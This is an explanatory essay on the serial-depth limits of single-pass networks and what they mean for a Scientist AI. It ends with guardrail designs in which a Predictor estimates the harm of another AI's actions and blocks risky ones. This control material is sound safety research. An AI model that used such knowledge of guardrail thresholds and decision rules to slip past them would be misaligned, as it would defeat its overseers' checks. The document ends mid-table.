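# Which uses of a non-agentic Scientist AI need multi-step reasoning?

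## What makes a problem need many steps in sequence?

A computation can be measured by its total work and its serial depth. Total work is the number of elementary operations in it. Serial depth is the length of the longest chain of operations in which each needs the result of the one before. Adding up a million numbers takes 999,999 additions but has little depth, because a machine with enough processors can add the numbers in pairs, add the 500,000 results in pairs, and reach the total after 20 rounds. Running a program for a million steps may take no more work than that, but if every step acts on the memory that the last one left behind, extra processors don't help and the job may take a million rounds. *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* (Liu, Preechakul and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the difference with Sudoku. In an easy puzzle, a solver can fill in many blanks independently, but in a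 hard one each blank depends on others, so a second solver is little help.

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes the Scientist AI, a system without goals of its own that answers questions with probabilities. Its designers want it to help with scientific research, block harmful actions by other AIs and support research on safer AI. Suppose the system's Predictor, the part that returns the probabilities, has to answer in a single pass, running the input through the network's layers once with no intermediate text. It can then do an enormous number of computations, but only a limited number in sequence.

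### Circuits and the class TC0

Complexity theorists study depth with Boolean circuits, which are networks of simple logic gates without loops. A circuit's size is how many gates it contains, and its depth is how many of them a signal has to pass through on the longest route to the output. Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah explain in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (2026) that a circuit of depth d runs in time proportional to d when every gate has its own processor. The depth of the shallowest circuit for a function is therefore the minimum amount of serial computation the function needs, however much hardware is available.

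The definition needs a limit on circuit size. A shallow circuit can compute any function by listing the right answer to every possible input, but for 300-bit inputs the list would have more entries than the observable universe has atoms. Theorists therefore consider only circuits whose size grows as a polynomial in the input length, n.

The class TC0 contains the problems that such circuits can solve with a fixed number of layers, however long the input is. The gates may be AND, OR, NOT and majority, each with any number of inputs. A majority gate outputs 1 when more than half of its inputs are 1, so a circuit can count within one layer, and a fixed number of layers is enough to add up or sort a long list of numbers. TC0 is contained in NC1, which is contained in L, which is contained in P. NC1 circuits use gates with two inputs, and their depth can grow with the logarithm of the input length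 n. L contains the problems that a program can solve with about log n bits of working memory, and P contains those that an ordinary program can solve in polynomial time.

### Transformers with and without written steps

A transformer, the type of network behind current language models, sends its input through a fixed stack of layers. In each layer, every position gathers a weighted average of information from other positions in parallel, and a small sub-network then processes each position separately. A longer input makes the computation wider but adds no layers. In *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, Merrill and Sabharwal (2023) start from their earlier proof that a single pass can solve only problems in TC0 if the precision of the network's numbers grows no faster than the logarithm of the input length. In *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently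 Serial Problems*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) prove a tighter limit for networks that round every number to a fixed number of digits, as real ones do. A single pass of such a network can solve only problems in AC0, the class without majority gates, whose circuits cannot determine whether most of their inputs are 1.

Some researchers have appended blank tokens to the input to give the model more positions to compute with before it answers, but this does not raise the limit. *Exact Expressive Power of Transformers with Padding* (2025) proves that transformers with polynomially many padding tokens solve exactly the problems in TC0. *Revisiting Padded Transformer Expressivity* (2026) arrives at the same two classes, AC0 for constant precision and TC0 for growing precision, across different types of attention and network widths. He, Fan and colleagues show in *Ceiling of a Task* (2026) that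 repeating the pass does not raise the limit either, because any procedure that makes a constant number of passes is still a shallow circuit, even if later passes take in the outputs of earlier ones.

A chain of thought, the intermediate reasoning that a model writes out before its answer, adds depth. Each written token is fed back into the first layer, so information that has already reached the last layer passes through all the layers again, and T written tokens allow up to T passes in sequence. *Towards Revealing the Mystery behind Chain of Thought* (Feng, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) is an early mathematical study of this effect on problems in mathematics and decision-making. According to Merrill and Sabharwal, the study showed how written steps let a transformer solve a modular arithmetic problem that it very likely cannot solve without them. Merrill and Sabharwal then worked out how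 the gain depends on the number of steps.

| Written steps, for an input of length n | What the transformer can solve | What it gains |
|---|---|---|
| None | At most TC0 | – |
| About log n | At most L | No concrete problem identified |
| About n | All regular languages, and some problems beyond them | Tracking the state of a machine with finitely many states |
| Polynomial in n | Exactly P | Solving systems of linear equalities, and every other polynomial-time task |

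Li and colleagues similarly showed that a transformer of fixed depth and precision can compute anything a circuit with T gates can, if it writes T steps. Both papers prove that suitable weights exist, but training may not find them. Merrill and Sabharwal's constructions also idealise the attention mechanism and slightly change how the network normalises its inputs.

A procedure can have many steps and still gain little computational depth. Diffusion models, for example, produce an output by removing noise from it over hundreds of rounds. Liu and colleagues prove that if the network used in each round is confined to TC0, then any problem the diffusion model solves with high probability is also in TC0, even with infinitely many rounds. The proof assumes that the network is well trained and that the output's complexity does not grow with the input.

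### Following a thousand pointers

Suppose 1,000 numbered boxes each hold the number of some box. The task is to start at box 1 and follow the numbers 1,000 times. The naive method takes 1,000 look-ups in strict order.

Repeated doubling takes about 10 rounds. In round one, a bank of processors works out, for every box at once, where two moves lead. In round two it joins these two-move jumps into four-move jumps, and after nine rounds it has a table of 512-move jumps. Because 1,000 = 512 + 256 + 128 + 64 + 32 + 8, six jumps complete the journey. The processors take each jump as soon as its table is ready and finish in round ten. This raises total work from 1,000 look-ups to about 9,000 but cuts depth by a factor of 100.

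A chain of thought that lists the 1,000 boxes one by one is therefore long, but the task needs only about ten rounds of doubling in sequence. That doesn't mean ten written tokens would be enough, because each round replaces a table of 1,000 entries and one token can hold roughly one entry. A network can make this saving if it can carry the whole table forward in its internal state. *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* (2025) proves that transformers whose number of layers grows with the logarithm of n can recognise regular languages and can decide whether a path joins two points in a graph. Following pointers is a simple case of the path problem. Under standard conjectures, no fixed number of layers is enough for either task. Running the same layers repeatedly has a similar effect. *Exact Expressive Power of Transformers with Padding* shows that about log n repetitions take a padded transformer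 from TC0 to TC1, where depth may grow with the logarithm of n.

Doubling works here because the situation at any moment is one of only 1,000 boxes, so a table of all possible jumps stays small. Many processes have too many possible situations for such a table. In Rule 110, each cell in a row is black or white, and a list of eight cases fixes its next colour from its present colour and those of its two neighbours. The obvious way to find the colour of one cell after 1,000 updates is to compute the rows one after another. A table of jumps would need an entry for every possible row, which means 2^1000 entries for a row of 1,000 cells. Nobody knows a general method with much less depth. Theorists have proved that predicting Rule 110 is P-complete, which means that a shallow method for it would yield a shallow method for every problem in P. Most of them think that no such method exists, but this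 is unproven, so Liu and colleagues go further than the proof when they write that such simple rules can "forbid shortcuts".

The same reasoning applies to the circuit value problem, where the input describes a circuit and the task is to compute its output. Liu and colleagues draw a rule of thumb from this case that a problem is probably serial if it looks like a long line of small computations, each of which depends on the last. The rule can mislead, since the pointer example has exactly that form but isn't serial. A better test is how much information has to pass from one step to the next. Doubling can shorten the process when only a modest number of states are possible, but generally not when the state is a long string of bits.

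This literature defines "serial" in two ways. Liu et al. call a problem inherently serial if no circuit of polynomial size solves it with a depth polynomial in log n. He et al. call a task serial if circuits of fixed depth fail on it. Their main example is combining a list of elements of A5, which can be pictured as the 60 rotations that map an icosahedron onto itself, into a single rotation. They report that on random lists no shallow circuit does noticeably better than a 1 in 60 guess, so they call the task maximally serial. But rotations can be combined in pairs, like numbers in a sum, so 128 of them reduce to one in seven rounds. The task is therefore parallel by Liu et al.'s definition. A claim that some use of a Scientist AI needs serial reasoning should specify the depth required, because a depth of seven and a depth of a thousand place very different demands on a network.

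### Probabilistic inference

The main obstacle to computing probabilities is often the total amount of work. A Bayesian network is a diagram of uncertain quantities, each with a table that gives its probabilities for every combination of values of the quantities pointing to it. The direct way to find the exact probability of one quantity given some observations is to add up the probabilities of all combinations of values of the unobserved quantities. With n yes-or-no quantities, the sum can have 2^n terms.

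Gregory Cooper proved in 1990 that exact inference in Bayesian networks is NP-hard in general. *A combination of exact algorithms for inference on Bayesian belief networks* describes the worst-case running time of exact methods as exponential in the size of the network. Inference is hard because any logical formula about n fair coin flips can be encoded as a network whose last node is true exactly when the formula is. The probability that this node is true equals the number of combinations of flips that satisfy the formula, divided by 2^n. Exact inference can therefore count solutions, which makes it #P-hard, meaning at least as hard as every problem of counting the solutions to a condition that is easy to check. Even deciding whether the probability is above zero is NP-hard, because it determines whether the formula has any solution, which is the standard example of an NP-hard question.

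Approximate inference is also NP-hard in the worst case. CNRS's *Computational complexity of Bayesian inference*, a page from the French national research centre, credits that result to Paul Dagum and Michael Luby in 1993. A small construction illustrates why. Add to the network a rare event Z, independent of the coin flips, with probability 2^(−2n), and let the observation be "the formula is true or Z happened". If the formula has no solution, Z must have happened, so its probability given the observation is 1. If the formula has at least one solution, it is true with probability at least 2^(−n), so the probability of Z given the observation is at most 2^(−n). For all but the smallest n, an estimate with an error of 0.4 would still distinguish the two cases. Any method that reliably gave even such a rough estimate would therefore solve an NP-hard problem.

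A chain of thought does not make inference exact either. A transformer that writes out polynomially many steps can solve the problems in P, but NP-hard problems lie outside P unless P equals NP. Liu and colleagues restrict their hypothesis on the same grounds, that beyond P the main obstacle is exponential computation and serial computation is secondary. The 2^n terms of the sum can be computed independently, so with 2^n processors the whole calculation would be shallow. The plan of Bengio and colleagues allows for inexact inference, since they expect the trained network to get closer to the one correct solution as computing power grows but do not claim that it will reach it.

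Many networks are far easier than the worst case. Suppose that the weather on each of 1,000 days depends only on the weather of the day before. Updating the forecast day by day takes 1,000 sequential steps, but multiplying the tables of neighbouring days together in pairs, as with the rotations, takes 10 rounds. A single pass then has to handle a depth of about ten, and a long chain that went through the days in order would add no information. For networks with no such structure, according to the CNRS page, simplification is the only option, and sampling is one general-purpose way to simplify.

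### When averaging parallel samples helps

Under a single-pass limit, every answer from the Predictor must come from a single pass, but we can still run several independent passes and average their answers. Averaging reduces random error. If one sampled answer to a yes-or-no question is right 60% of the time and the errors are independent, a majority vote over 101 samples is right about 98% of the time. For numerical estimates, the average of 100 independent estimates has a tenth of the standard deviation of a single one.

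Sampling also works for the sums in probability theory. To estimate the probability of an outcome, one can draw many random scenarios in parallel and count how often the outcome occurs. This works less well when the observations are improbable. If only one random scenario in a million matches the observations, a million samples yield on average one useful sample. In the construction with the rare event Z, only about one scenario in 2^n matches when the formula has a single solution.

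A majority vote over many parallel passes cannot make up for missing depth, because it adds only one more majority gate and the result is still a shallow circuit. *Let Me Think!* (Mirtaheri, Edelman and colleagues, 2025) proves a theorem of this kind for a graph problem. The model is given a graph with a starting point and two possible destinations, exactly one of which is connected to the starting point, and has to pick that one. One chain of thought of polynomial length solves every case. Provided that TC0 does not contain all of L, the accuracy of a majority vote over polynomially many chains of constant length tends to one half, which is no better than guessing.

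A simplified model in the same paper quantifies the loss. The graph consists of two separate paths, each 1,000 edges long, and the algorithm can look up the neighbours of one point at a time. It can always succeed with 999 look-ups, but with 499 or fewer it is right exactly half the time, so a majority vote over many runs does no better than chance. Other graphs have a chain of junctions, each offering a short and a long way round. On these, runs with too few look-ups do slightly better than chance, but the number of runs a vote would need grows exponentially with the number of junctions. The look-up model is an abstraction of how transformers reason over graphs, and Mirtaheri and colleagues defend it on heuristic grounds.

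Experiments with language models show the same division, though less cleanly. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) describes a test on tasks that require carrying out many steps. At each turn, a Gemma 3 model without a chain of thought answered by majority vote over enough parallel samples to match the average number of tokens in a chain. Voting improved results only marginally, far less than a chain did. The paper contrasts this with earlier work that found voting highly competitive on mathematics and common-sense questions. For reasoning models, Aggarwal and Welleck (2025), in *L1*, found voting almost always worse than a longer chain with the same number of tokens, though it still gave gains of more than 10% in some cases. Voting can evidently help in mathematics without matching a chain, plausibly because a model often has a fair chance of reaching the answer in each attempt.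 In long execution tasks, by contrast, a single early mistake spoils everything after it.

### How far the theory reaches

It is only a conjecture that TC0 is smaller than NC1, and nobody has proved even that it is smaller than P. If TC0 turned out to equal NC1, combining rotations would have a shallow solution, and the result about guessing at 1 in 60 would no longer hold. The limit for constant precision doesn't depend on a conjecture, because theorists have proved that AC0 is smaller than TC0. Li and colleagues can therefore state unconditionally that a constant-precision transformer cannot combine permutations of five objects in a single pass.

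Most of the theorems also concern worst cases. If a problem is outside TC0, no shallow circuit solves it on every input, but He and colleagues point out that one may still succeed on all but a vanishing fraction of inputs. They therefore define two stricter grades. On an "average-case serial" task, every shallow circuit fails on some constant share of the inputs, and on a "maximally serial" task, every shallow circuit does no better than guessing. Few practical tasks have a proven place on this scale. Liu and colleagues add that a parallel method may approximate the solution to a serial problem well enough for practical use, and they recommend looking for coarser versions of hard problems. In reinforcement learning, for instance, a system can estimate the value of an action over a limited number of future steps. The estimated probability of a harm is also a coarse quantity, at least when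 the decision depends only on whether it exceeds a threshold.

Finally, the theory describes what happens as inputs grow without limit while the network stays the same. It reveals very little about a given network at a given input length, and the fixed depth of a real network is not small. Brown-Cohen and colleagues calculated upper bounds on depth for four of Google's Gemma 3 models, counting each addition or multiplication of two numbers as one step. At the longest input each model accepts, a single pass has a depth of at most 4,490 steps in the smallest model and 11,662 in the largest. Doubling the input adds only 20 steps to the largest model's bound. Much of this depth comes from arithmetic inside each layer, so the number of layers is a better guide to how many dependent look-ups fit into one pass. A network with a few dozen layers that completes one round of look-ups per layer can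 fit the ten rounds of doubling, but not a thousand look-ups in strict order.

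## How much can a trained network work out in one pass?

The number of layers limits how many dependent steps fit into a single pass, but training determines how many of them a network uses. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, from September 2025, measures this with a simple task. The researchers gave each language model a dictionary that pairs common five-letter words with whole numbers from −99 to 99, then listed some of the words and asked for the sum of their numbers. For each word, the model has to look up a number and add it to the total. The prompt contains everything the model needs, so the test requires no outside knowledge or planning.

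The researchers looked for the longest list that each model could add up correctly at least 80% of the time. When they told models to answer directly, even very large ones failed on lists of more than six words, including Qwen3 32B, Gemma 3 27B, DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2, which has about a trillion parameters. DeepSeek-V3 could not manage four words. Its reasoning version, R1, which writes out a chain of thought, managed more than 100. Among other reasoning models, Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 120 words, Grok 4 reached 384, Claude 4 Sonnet 432 and GPT-5 2,176. R1 also had extra training in how to use written steps, so the comparison with DeepSeek-V3 does not isolate the effect of writing them out. But prompting ordinary models for a chain of thought also improved their results substantially. These models are all from 2025, and newer ones may do better without written steps.

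A transformer could in theory learn to do this sum in one pass, as the researchers acknowledge, so circuit depth doesn't explain the limit of six words. Small errors may be enough to explain it. If a model handled each word correctly 96% of the time, independently of the others, it would get only about 80% of six-word lists right. At 99% per word, it would have the same accuracy on 22-word lists. A modest gain in reliability may therefore greatly raise the limit on direct answers.

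In a harder version, each word stood for a 2×2 matrix and the models had to multiply the matrices together. Theorists think that no fixed number of layers can do this for lists of every length. Without written steps, the models could not multiply even two matrices, which takes eight multiplications and four additions. The models therefore failed at a single step, which is little evidence about how they handle long chains. The answer also consists of four numbers, which a model writes one token at a time, so a "direct answer" in these experiments is only approximately a single pass.

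The researchers also tested whether a series of direct answers could replace a chain of thought. They gave the models one word per turn and asked for the new running total each time. All but the two smallest models were almost always right on the first turn, but the best of them, Qwen3 32B, fell below 50% accuracy within 15 turns. One cause was the models' own mistakes. When the researchers planted wrong totals in the record of earlier turns, even models with more than 200 billion parameters made more errors in later turns. Reasoning models were not affected. Removing older turns from the prompt helped, which suggests that a program calling a network repeatedly should carefully control which earlier answers it includes in the prompt.

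### Combining two facts

Factual questions can test a much shorter chain. Suppose a model has learned who Anna's closest friend is and when that friend was born. To answer "When was Anna's closest friend born?", it has to find the friend first and then the date. Researchers call this a two-hop question. A network with dozens of layers should easily have room for two look-ups in sequence, so if a model has learned both facts and still fails, the likely cause is its training.

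A correct answer is weaker evidence of multi-step reasoning than it looks, because the model may have learned a shortcut. Yang, Kassner and colleagues, in *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, give the example of asking which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. A model could answer correctly by associating the actress with the United States, without working out the year. The researchers therefore excluded questions whose first and last items might have appeared together in the training data.

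For a more tightly controlled test, researchers fine-tuned models including Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o on invented facts (*Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, 2024). Without writing out intermediate steps, the models could not combine two invented facts, but they could sometimes combine an invented fact with a real one. So a network can combine facts in a single pass, but apparently knowing both facts is not always enough.

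Karmim, Martí and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure*, tested how training text affects a model's ability to combine facts. Their training text included passages that combined facts about one group of fictional people, but gave only single facts about a second group. Models that answered 97% of the single-fact questions correctly still failed on combined questions. The researchers then tried nine ways of adding combined facts to the training text. This helped models answer new questions about the people in those passages, but never about people in the other group.

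According to the survey of earlier work in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026), a network's lower layers often correctly identify the person who links the two facts, but its higher layers then fail to use that result. The survey also describes the failures as inconsistent across subjects and settings. Success on one subject is therefore a poor guide to performance on another, even when both need the same number of steps.

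### Storing slow calculations as fast judgement

Chess networks can do much more in one pass, because they are trained on a vast number of examples of the exact judgement they have to make. In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) took positions from 10 million human games and had the chess engine Stockfish 16 evaluate every legal move. Stockfish spent 50 milliseconds on each move, searching through possible continuations to estimate the chance of winning. The 15.3 billion estimates took 8,864 days of computing time, about 24 years. The researchers then trained transformers to predict Stockfish's estimate directly from the position and the move.

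This is an example of amortised inference. A slow procedure answers many questions in advance, and training compresses the answers into a network that can quickly give approximate answers to new ones. Memorising the answers would not be enough, because only 1.33% of the starting positions in the test puzzles also appeared in the training data.

The chess transformer's output resembles what the Predictor of a Scientist AI would return. The network takes a position and a proposed move, and returns a probability distribution over 128 ranges of winning chances. To choose a move, a program runs one pass for each legal move and picks the move with the best expected result. A typical position has about 30 legal moves, but the passes are independent and could run at the same time.

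The largest network has 270 million parameters and 16 layers. It found every move of the solution in 95.4% of 10,000 chess puzzles. In fast online games against humans it reached an Elo rating of 2,895, which Ruoss and colleagues call grandmaster level, but it was rated only 2,299 against other programs. A player with a 200-point Elo lead can expect to score about 75% of the points. Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski (2026), in *Beyond Search-Imitation*, object to the grandmaster label, partly because online ratings run well above ordinary tournament ratings and nobody has tested such networks in long games.

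The rating also includes a little help from search. The training data gave every forced win the same value of 100%, so the network could not distinguish a win in three moves from a win in five, and it sometimes switched between plans without finishing the game. When its five best moves all seemed certain to win, the program used Stockfish to confirm this and choose among them.

Deeper networks generally solved more puzzles, up to a point. In tests with about 9 million parameters, networks with 2 layers solved 55% of the puzzles, those with 4 layers solved 41%, those with 8 solved 80%, and those with 16 solved 81%. Using 32 layers brought no further gain. Ruoss and colleagues kept the number of parameters constant, so their deeper networks were also narrower.

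Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, studied how a 15-layer network from Leela Chess Zero, an open-source chess program, arrives at a move. They found that it processes different candidate moves largely in parallel. Miłosz and colleagues cite evidence that networks of this kind also represent good moves several turns ahead. Evidently, training can build some look-ahead into a single pass through the layers.

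### What search still adds

The best-known example of this kind of training is AlphaGo Zero, which DeepMind built in 2017 to play Go. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues explain in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* how it combines a network with a tree search. The network estimates in one pass the chance of winning from a position and how promising each move is. The search runs many simulations. Each starts at the current position and moves down the tree of possible moves, favouring those with a high estimated value or that earlier simulations have rarely tried. When a simulation reaches a new position, the network evaluates that position in one pass, and the program updates the average value of each move that led there. Later simulations use the updated averages, so the search is a serial computation made of many single passes.

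The share of simulations that pass through each move is usually a better guide to play than the network's initial output. Silver and colleagues trained the network to reproduce these shares and to predict the winner. The improved network made the search stronger, and the stronger search produced better training examples. After 40 days and 29 million games, the network was rated 3,055 on its own and 5,185 with five seconds of search per move. AlphaGo Fan, which used search to beat the European champion in 2015, was rated 3,144, so the new network came close to it without looking ahead.

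The gap also appears in *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (2026), where the rating of a network trained with limited computing power rises from 1,658 to 3,251 when it can run 100,000 searches per move. The last tenfold increase in searches added 137 points, far less than earlier increases. The table lists these programs alongside those in the tournament that Ruoss and colleagues ran. Different experiments use different rating scales, so ratings can be compared only within a row or among the rows for that tournament.

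| Program | Without search | With search | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero (Go) | 3,055 | 5,185 | 2,130 |
| AlphaZero, move network (tournament) | 1,777 | 2,470 | 693 |
| AlphaZero, value network (tournament) | 1,992 | 2,470 | 478 |
| Leela Chess Zero, move network (tournament) | 2,292 | 2,858 | 566 |
| Leela Chess Zero, value network (tournament) | 2,418 | 2,858 | 440 |
| Chess transformer and its teacher, Stockfish at 50 ms per move (tournament) | 2,299 | 2,711 | 412 |
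| Chess network of 2026 with limited computing power | 1,658 | 3,251 | 1,593 |

Most of these programs use the network in their search, so a better network also improves the search, and the difference does not measure a fixed limit of single-pass play. The comparison with Stockfish is cleaner because the teacher stayed the same. Stockfish's lead of 412 Elo points corresponds to winning about 91% of the available game points. On puzzles, the transformer solved 95.4% and Stockfish 99.8%, which means the transformer failed 23 times as often. Such failures matter in a game of many moves because one bad mistake can be enough to lose.

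Forced checkmates show where the failures occur. In a mate-in-five puzzle, one side can checkmate in five moves whatever the opponent does. Miłosz and colleagues tested the same Leela network that Lin and colleagues examined, with one pass per position, and counted a puzzle as solved only if every move kept the forced mate. The last column below is each success rate divided by the rate for the next shorter mate. This roughly estimates how often the network found the first move, assuming that the rest of the puzzle was as hard as a typical mate one move shorter.

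| Moves to checkmate | Puzzles solved | Estimated accuracy on the first move |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.9% | 99.9% |
| 2 | 98.8% | 98.9% |
| 3 | 92.6% | 93.7% |
| 4 | 77.2% | 83.3% |
| 5 | 58.0% | 75.2% |

The decline is therefore partly due to longer combinations being harder to see from the start, as well as giving more chances to go wrong. Lin and colleagues measured 70.7% on a different set of mate-in-five puzzles, so the exact figure depends on the selection and scoring, but their results also fall steadily with length. AlphaGo Zero had a similar weakness during training. It was slow to learn ladders, capturing sequences that can run across the whole board, although human beginners learn them early. A lack of depth is a plausible reason, because each move in a ladder forces the next, but Silver and colleagues do not test this.

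Some of the failures are unrelated to depth. Lin and colleagues describe a position in which the network gave the move that delivers immediate checkmate a probability of 28.8% and another move 35.8%. They traced the mistake to the network giving too much weight to defensive considerations linked to the pawn on g2, which led it to a more cautious move. Miłosz and colleagues found that the right move ranked second in 71% of the puzzles the network failed. They cite work by Sandmann and colleagues on a smaller network, in which the middle layers often found the winning move and the last layers then replaced it with a safer one.

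Better training can recover part of this loss. Miłosz and colleagues raised accuracy on mates in four from 77% to 81% with about 2,000 more training steps on games the network played against itself without search. Training on puzzles alone improved its puzzle-solving more but made it about 260 points weaker as a player. A single pass can do only a limited amount of computation, and the training objective affects which judgements it handles well.

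### Which questions gain from written steps

In a 2024 meta-analysis, Zayne Sprague and colleagues found that chain of thought helped mainly with mathematics and symbolic problems. These problems require a model to work out an exact intermediate result and then use it, as in the running sum. Judging whether a sentence is plausible may instead depend on many weak clues that a network can weigh at the same time.

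Research on reasoning models has since found gains in a wider range of tasks. *Inference Time Scaling for Complex Tasks* (2025) compares nine models, some conventional and some trained to reason at length, on mathematics and science, calendar planning, navigation, spatial reasoning and two new sets of NP-hard problems. All of these tasks can benefit from step-by-step working. Calendar planning requires a model to keep track of several constraints and revise a partial solution, even though it is not mathematics in the usual sense, so the result extends the earlier pattern more than it contradicts it. The study tested only complex tasks, so it can't show whether reasoning models also gain on simple recall or common-sense judgements.

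Written steps can help with a problem that is not inherently serial. The running sum has a shallow solution, yet written steps gave it one of the largest gains. Written steps do not guarantee a good result, but they help when the model has a procedure that makes good use of them. *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (2026) reports that, as of April 2026, its authors knew of no language model that had reached competition-level chess by reasoning in words. Chess engines that search were far stronger, with computer-chess ratings of 3,652 for Stockfish and 3,444 for Leela Chess Zero.

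### From these networks to a Scientist AI

There appear to be no published measurements of a complete Scientist AI as of October 2026. All of the evidence comes from networks trained to do other things, so it could overstate or understate how much a Scientist AI can work out in one pass.

The results for language models may understate what a trained network can work out in one pass. Language models are trained to produce good text, and recent ones also learn to reason at length before they answer, so their training gives them little reason to fit as much as possible into one pass. The Predictor would learn to give probabilities directly, much as the chess transformer learned to give winning chances. The researchers who ran the running-sum test also describe their results as observations about current models, which training on the specific task might change.

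But chess is unusually well suited to amortised inference. Its rules are exact, and Stockfish could label billions of positions at 50 milliseconds per move. For most scientific and practical questions, no program can compute the correct posterior, the probabilities that follow from the evidence, even given months. AlphaGo Zero had no stronger teacher and learned from its own search, but the rules of Go still determined the winner of every game. A Scientist AI could perhaps learn this way from formal proofs or from experiments with clear outcomes. If nothing checks the result of the slow calculation, the network could just as easily learn that calculation's errors.

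A Scientist AI would also face a far greater variety of questions than a chess network does. Every chess position has the same board and pieces, so practice on one helps with others. Karmim and colleagues' models learned to combine facts about some people, but this skill did not transfer to people whose facts were never combined in the training text. This matters most for questions about new substances, methods or events, where the network may have learned each relevant fact separately without being trained to connect them.

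AlphaGo Zero also shows a way to add depth without a chain of thought. Its network only makes single passes, and an ordinary program arranges them into a search that a person can inspect. The scaffold of a Scientist AI, the code that calls the Predictor and controls what gets released, could do something similar while each answer still came from one pass. In a board game, the rules determine the possible moves and when the program should stop. For an open-ended question, some part of the system would have to propose the possibilities, and the search could miss any that part didn't propose.

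## Can the probability of harm be judged in one pass?

A Scientist AI used as a guardrail checks another AI's actions before they take effect. The Predictor estimates how likely an action is to cause harm, and the scaffold uses that estimate to decide whether to allow it. The designers have published two versions of this decision rule, and both take the estimate as given, so how much reasoning a guardrail needs depends mostly on how hard the harm is to foresee.

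### From a probability to a decision

The 2025 proposal by Bengio and colleagues starts from the ambiguity of safety rules. Suppose a rule forbids disclosing private data, and an agent wants to send a customer list to a contractor. The rule could be read as forbidding any transfer outside the company or only publication. The guardrail estimates the probability that the action violates at least one plausible reading, and blocks the action if the estimate is above a threshold. A program can query the Predictor about each reading in a separate pass and run all the passes at the same time, so ambiguity increases the total computation but adds hardly any sequential steps.

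The proposal also lowers the threshold when the Predictor's estimate is uncertain and lets the guardrail refer ambiguous or high-risk cases to people. It rejects questions that assume an impossible event, because a probability conditional on such an event is undefined.

In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) measure the harm that releasing an answer would add. Their guardrail compares the log-odds of harm if the system releases the answer with the log-odds if it withholds the answer, where the log-odds of a probability p are ln(p/(1 − p)). If the probability of harm is 0.2% with the answer and 0.1% without it, releasing the answer raises the log-odds from about −6.91 to −6.21, a rise of about 0.69. The system withholds an answer when the rise is at least the threshold, so it would withhold this one at a threshold of 0.5.

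For small risks, this rule depends on the ratio between the two probabilities. A rise from one in a million to two in a million also scores 0.69, while a rise from 40% to 50% scores only 0.41 and would pass. The 2026 paper sets a minimum probability to avoid infinite log-odds. With a minimum of one in 10,000, the rise from one to two in a million would score zero. The rise from 40% to 50% would still pass, so a log-odds rule probably also needs an absolute limit on risk.

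The two harm questions differ only in whether the system releases the answer, so the scaffold can ask both at once. It needs an extra step when the answer is a forecast that could affect the event it predicts, such as a bank run. The scaffold then has to find a value that would still be accurate after its release, but it could test 100 candidate values in parallel, so the rule itself adds little sequential reasoning.

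The harm check assumes that withholding is the safe choice. If an agent proposes to open a relief valve on an overheating tank, blocking the action could cause the accident. The 2026 paper states this assumption and says that agents need a cautious default action instead.

Both designs allow more than one pass. In the 2026 version, the Predictor can answer directly or average its answers over intermediate statements, such as the steps of an argument, which a separate part of the system called the Explainer proposes. The 2025 proposal warns that direct answers can be incoherent, biased and easy to manipulate, and it recommends extra reasoning time when the system is used, which a single-pass guardrail would not have.

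### Guarding against the wrong theory

A probability of harm is only as good as the theories behind it. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) compares estimating this probability to consulting a committee in which one unknown member has the correct theory of the world. A majority vote could overrule that member. Following whoever predicts the most harm would be safe but would give implausible theories too much influence. The paper therefore looks for theories that are both plausible and pessimistic.

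Suppose three theories have posterior probabilities of 90%, 9% and 1%, and they predict that an action has a 0.1%, 5% and 60% risk of harm, respectively. The weighted average is 1.14%, which is below a 10% threshold, so the action would be allowed. The paper's first rule instead multiplies each theory's posterior probability by its predicted risk and uses the prediction of the theory with the largest product. Here that is the third theory, so the rule estimates the risk at 60% and blocks the action.

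The second rule ranks the theories from most to least probable, using their posterior probabilities. It keeps a theory if its probability is at least a chosen fraction of the combined probability of that theory and all those ranked above it. It then uses the highest risk that any of the kept theories predicts. With a fraction of 5%, the rule drops the third theory and puts the risk at 5%. With 0.5%, it keeps the third theory and puts the risk at 60%.

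The paper proves that, under certain conditions, each rule's estimate is at least as high as the true risk. Both proofs require the true theory to be on the list and to start with a nonzero probability. The first rule also needs independent observations from an unchanging source, and its guarantee holds only after an unknown amount of data. The second rule works with changing data, but its guarantee can fail with a small probability that the designer chooses. The fraction must be below this probability times the true theory's starting probability. With 1,024 equally likely theories and a 5% chance of failure, the fraction would have to be below about 0.005%, so even very unlikely theories could trigger a block.

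The researchers tested both rules on a simulated slot machine with ten arms. Each arm had ten random yes-or-no features, and its average reward was the number of features it shared with a hidden list. A reward above a certain limit made the machine explode and ended the episode. The limit was close to the average reward expected from the best arm, so the most profitable arms were also the most dangerous. The researchers ran 10,000 episodes of up to 25 turns each.

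With a very small fraction, the second rule prevented most explosions but rejected almost every action, so the agent earned little. With a fraction close to 1, it rarely rejected anything, and explosions were frequent. In between, it performed about as well as the weighted average. The first rule was about as cautious as the second with a small fraction, although the experiment violated its assumption of independent data. Even a guardrail that used the true theory allowed many explosions at a threshold of 10%, because a 10% risk on each of 25 turns gives a 93% chance of at least one explosion.

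There were only 1,024 possible hidden lists, so a program could calculate the risk under each in parallel and take the highest. A real-world guardrail would have too many theories to list, so it would have to search for a plausible one that predicts harm. The 2024 paper describes this search as an open problem. It suggests using amortised inference to find such theories, and working with partial explanations, like the stories people tell about what could go wrong. In a single pass, the Predictor would have to take the relevant story into account without writing it down.

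### Four kinds of harm judgement

The necessary reasoning varies greatly with the type of harm.

| Judgement | Example | Serial reasoning |
|---|---|---|
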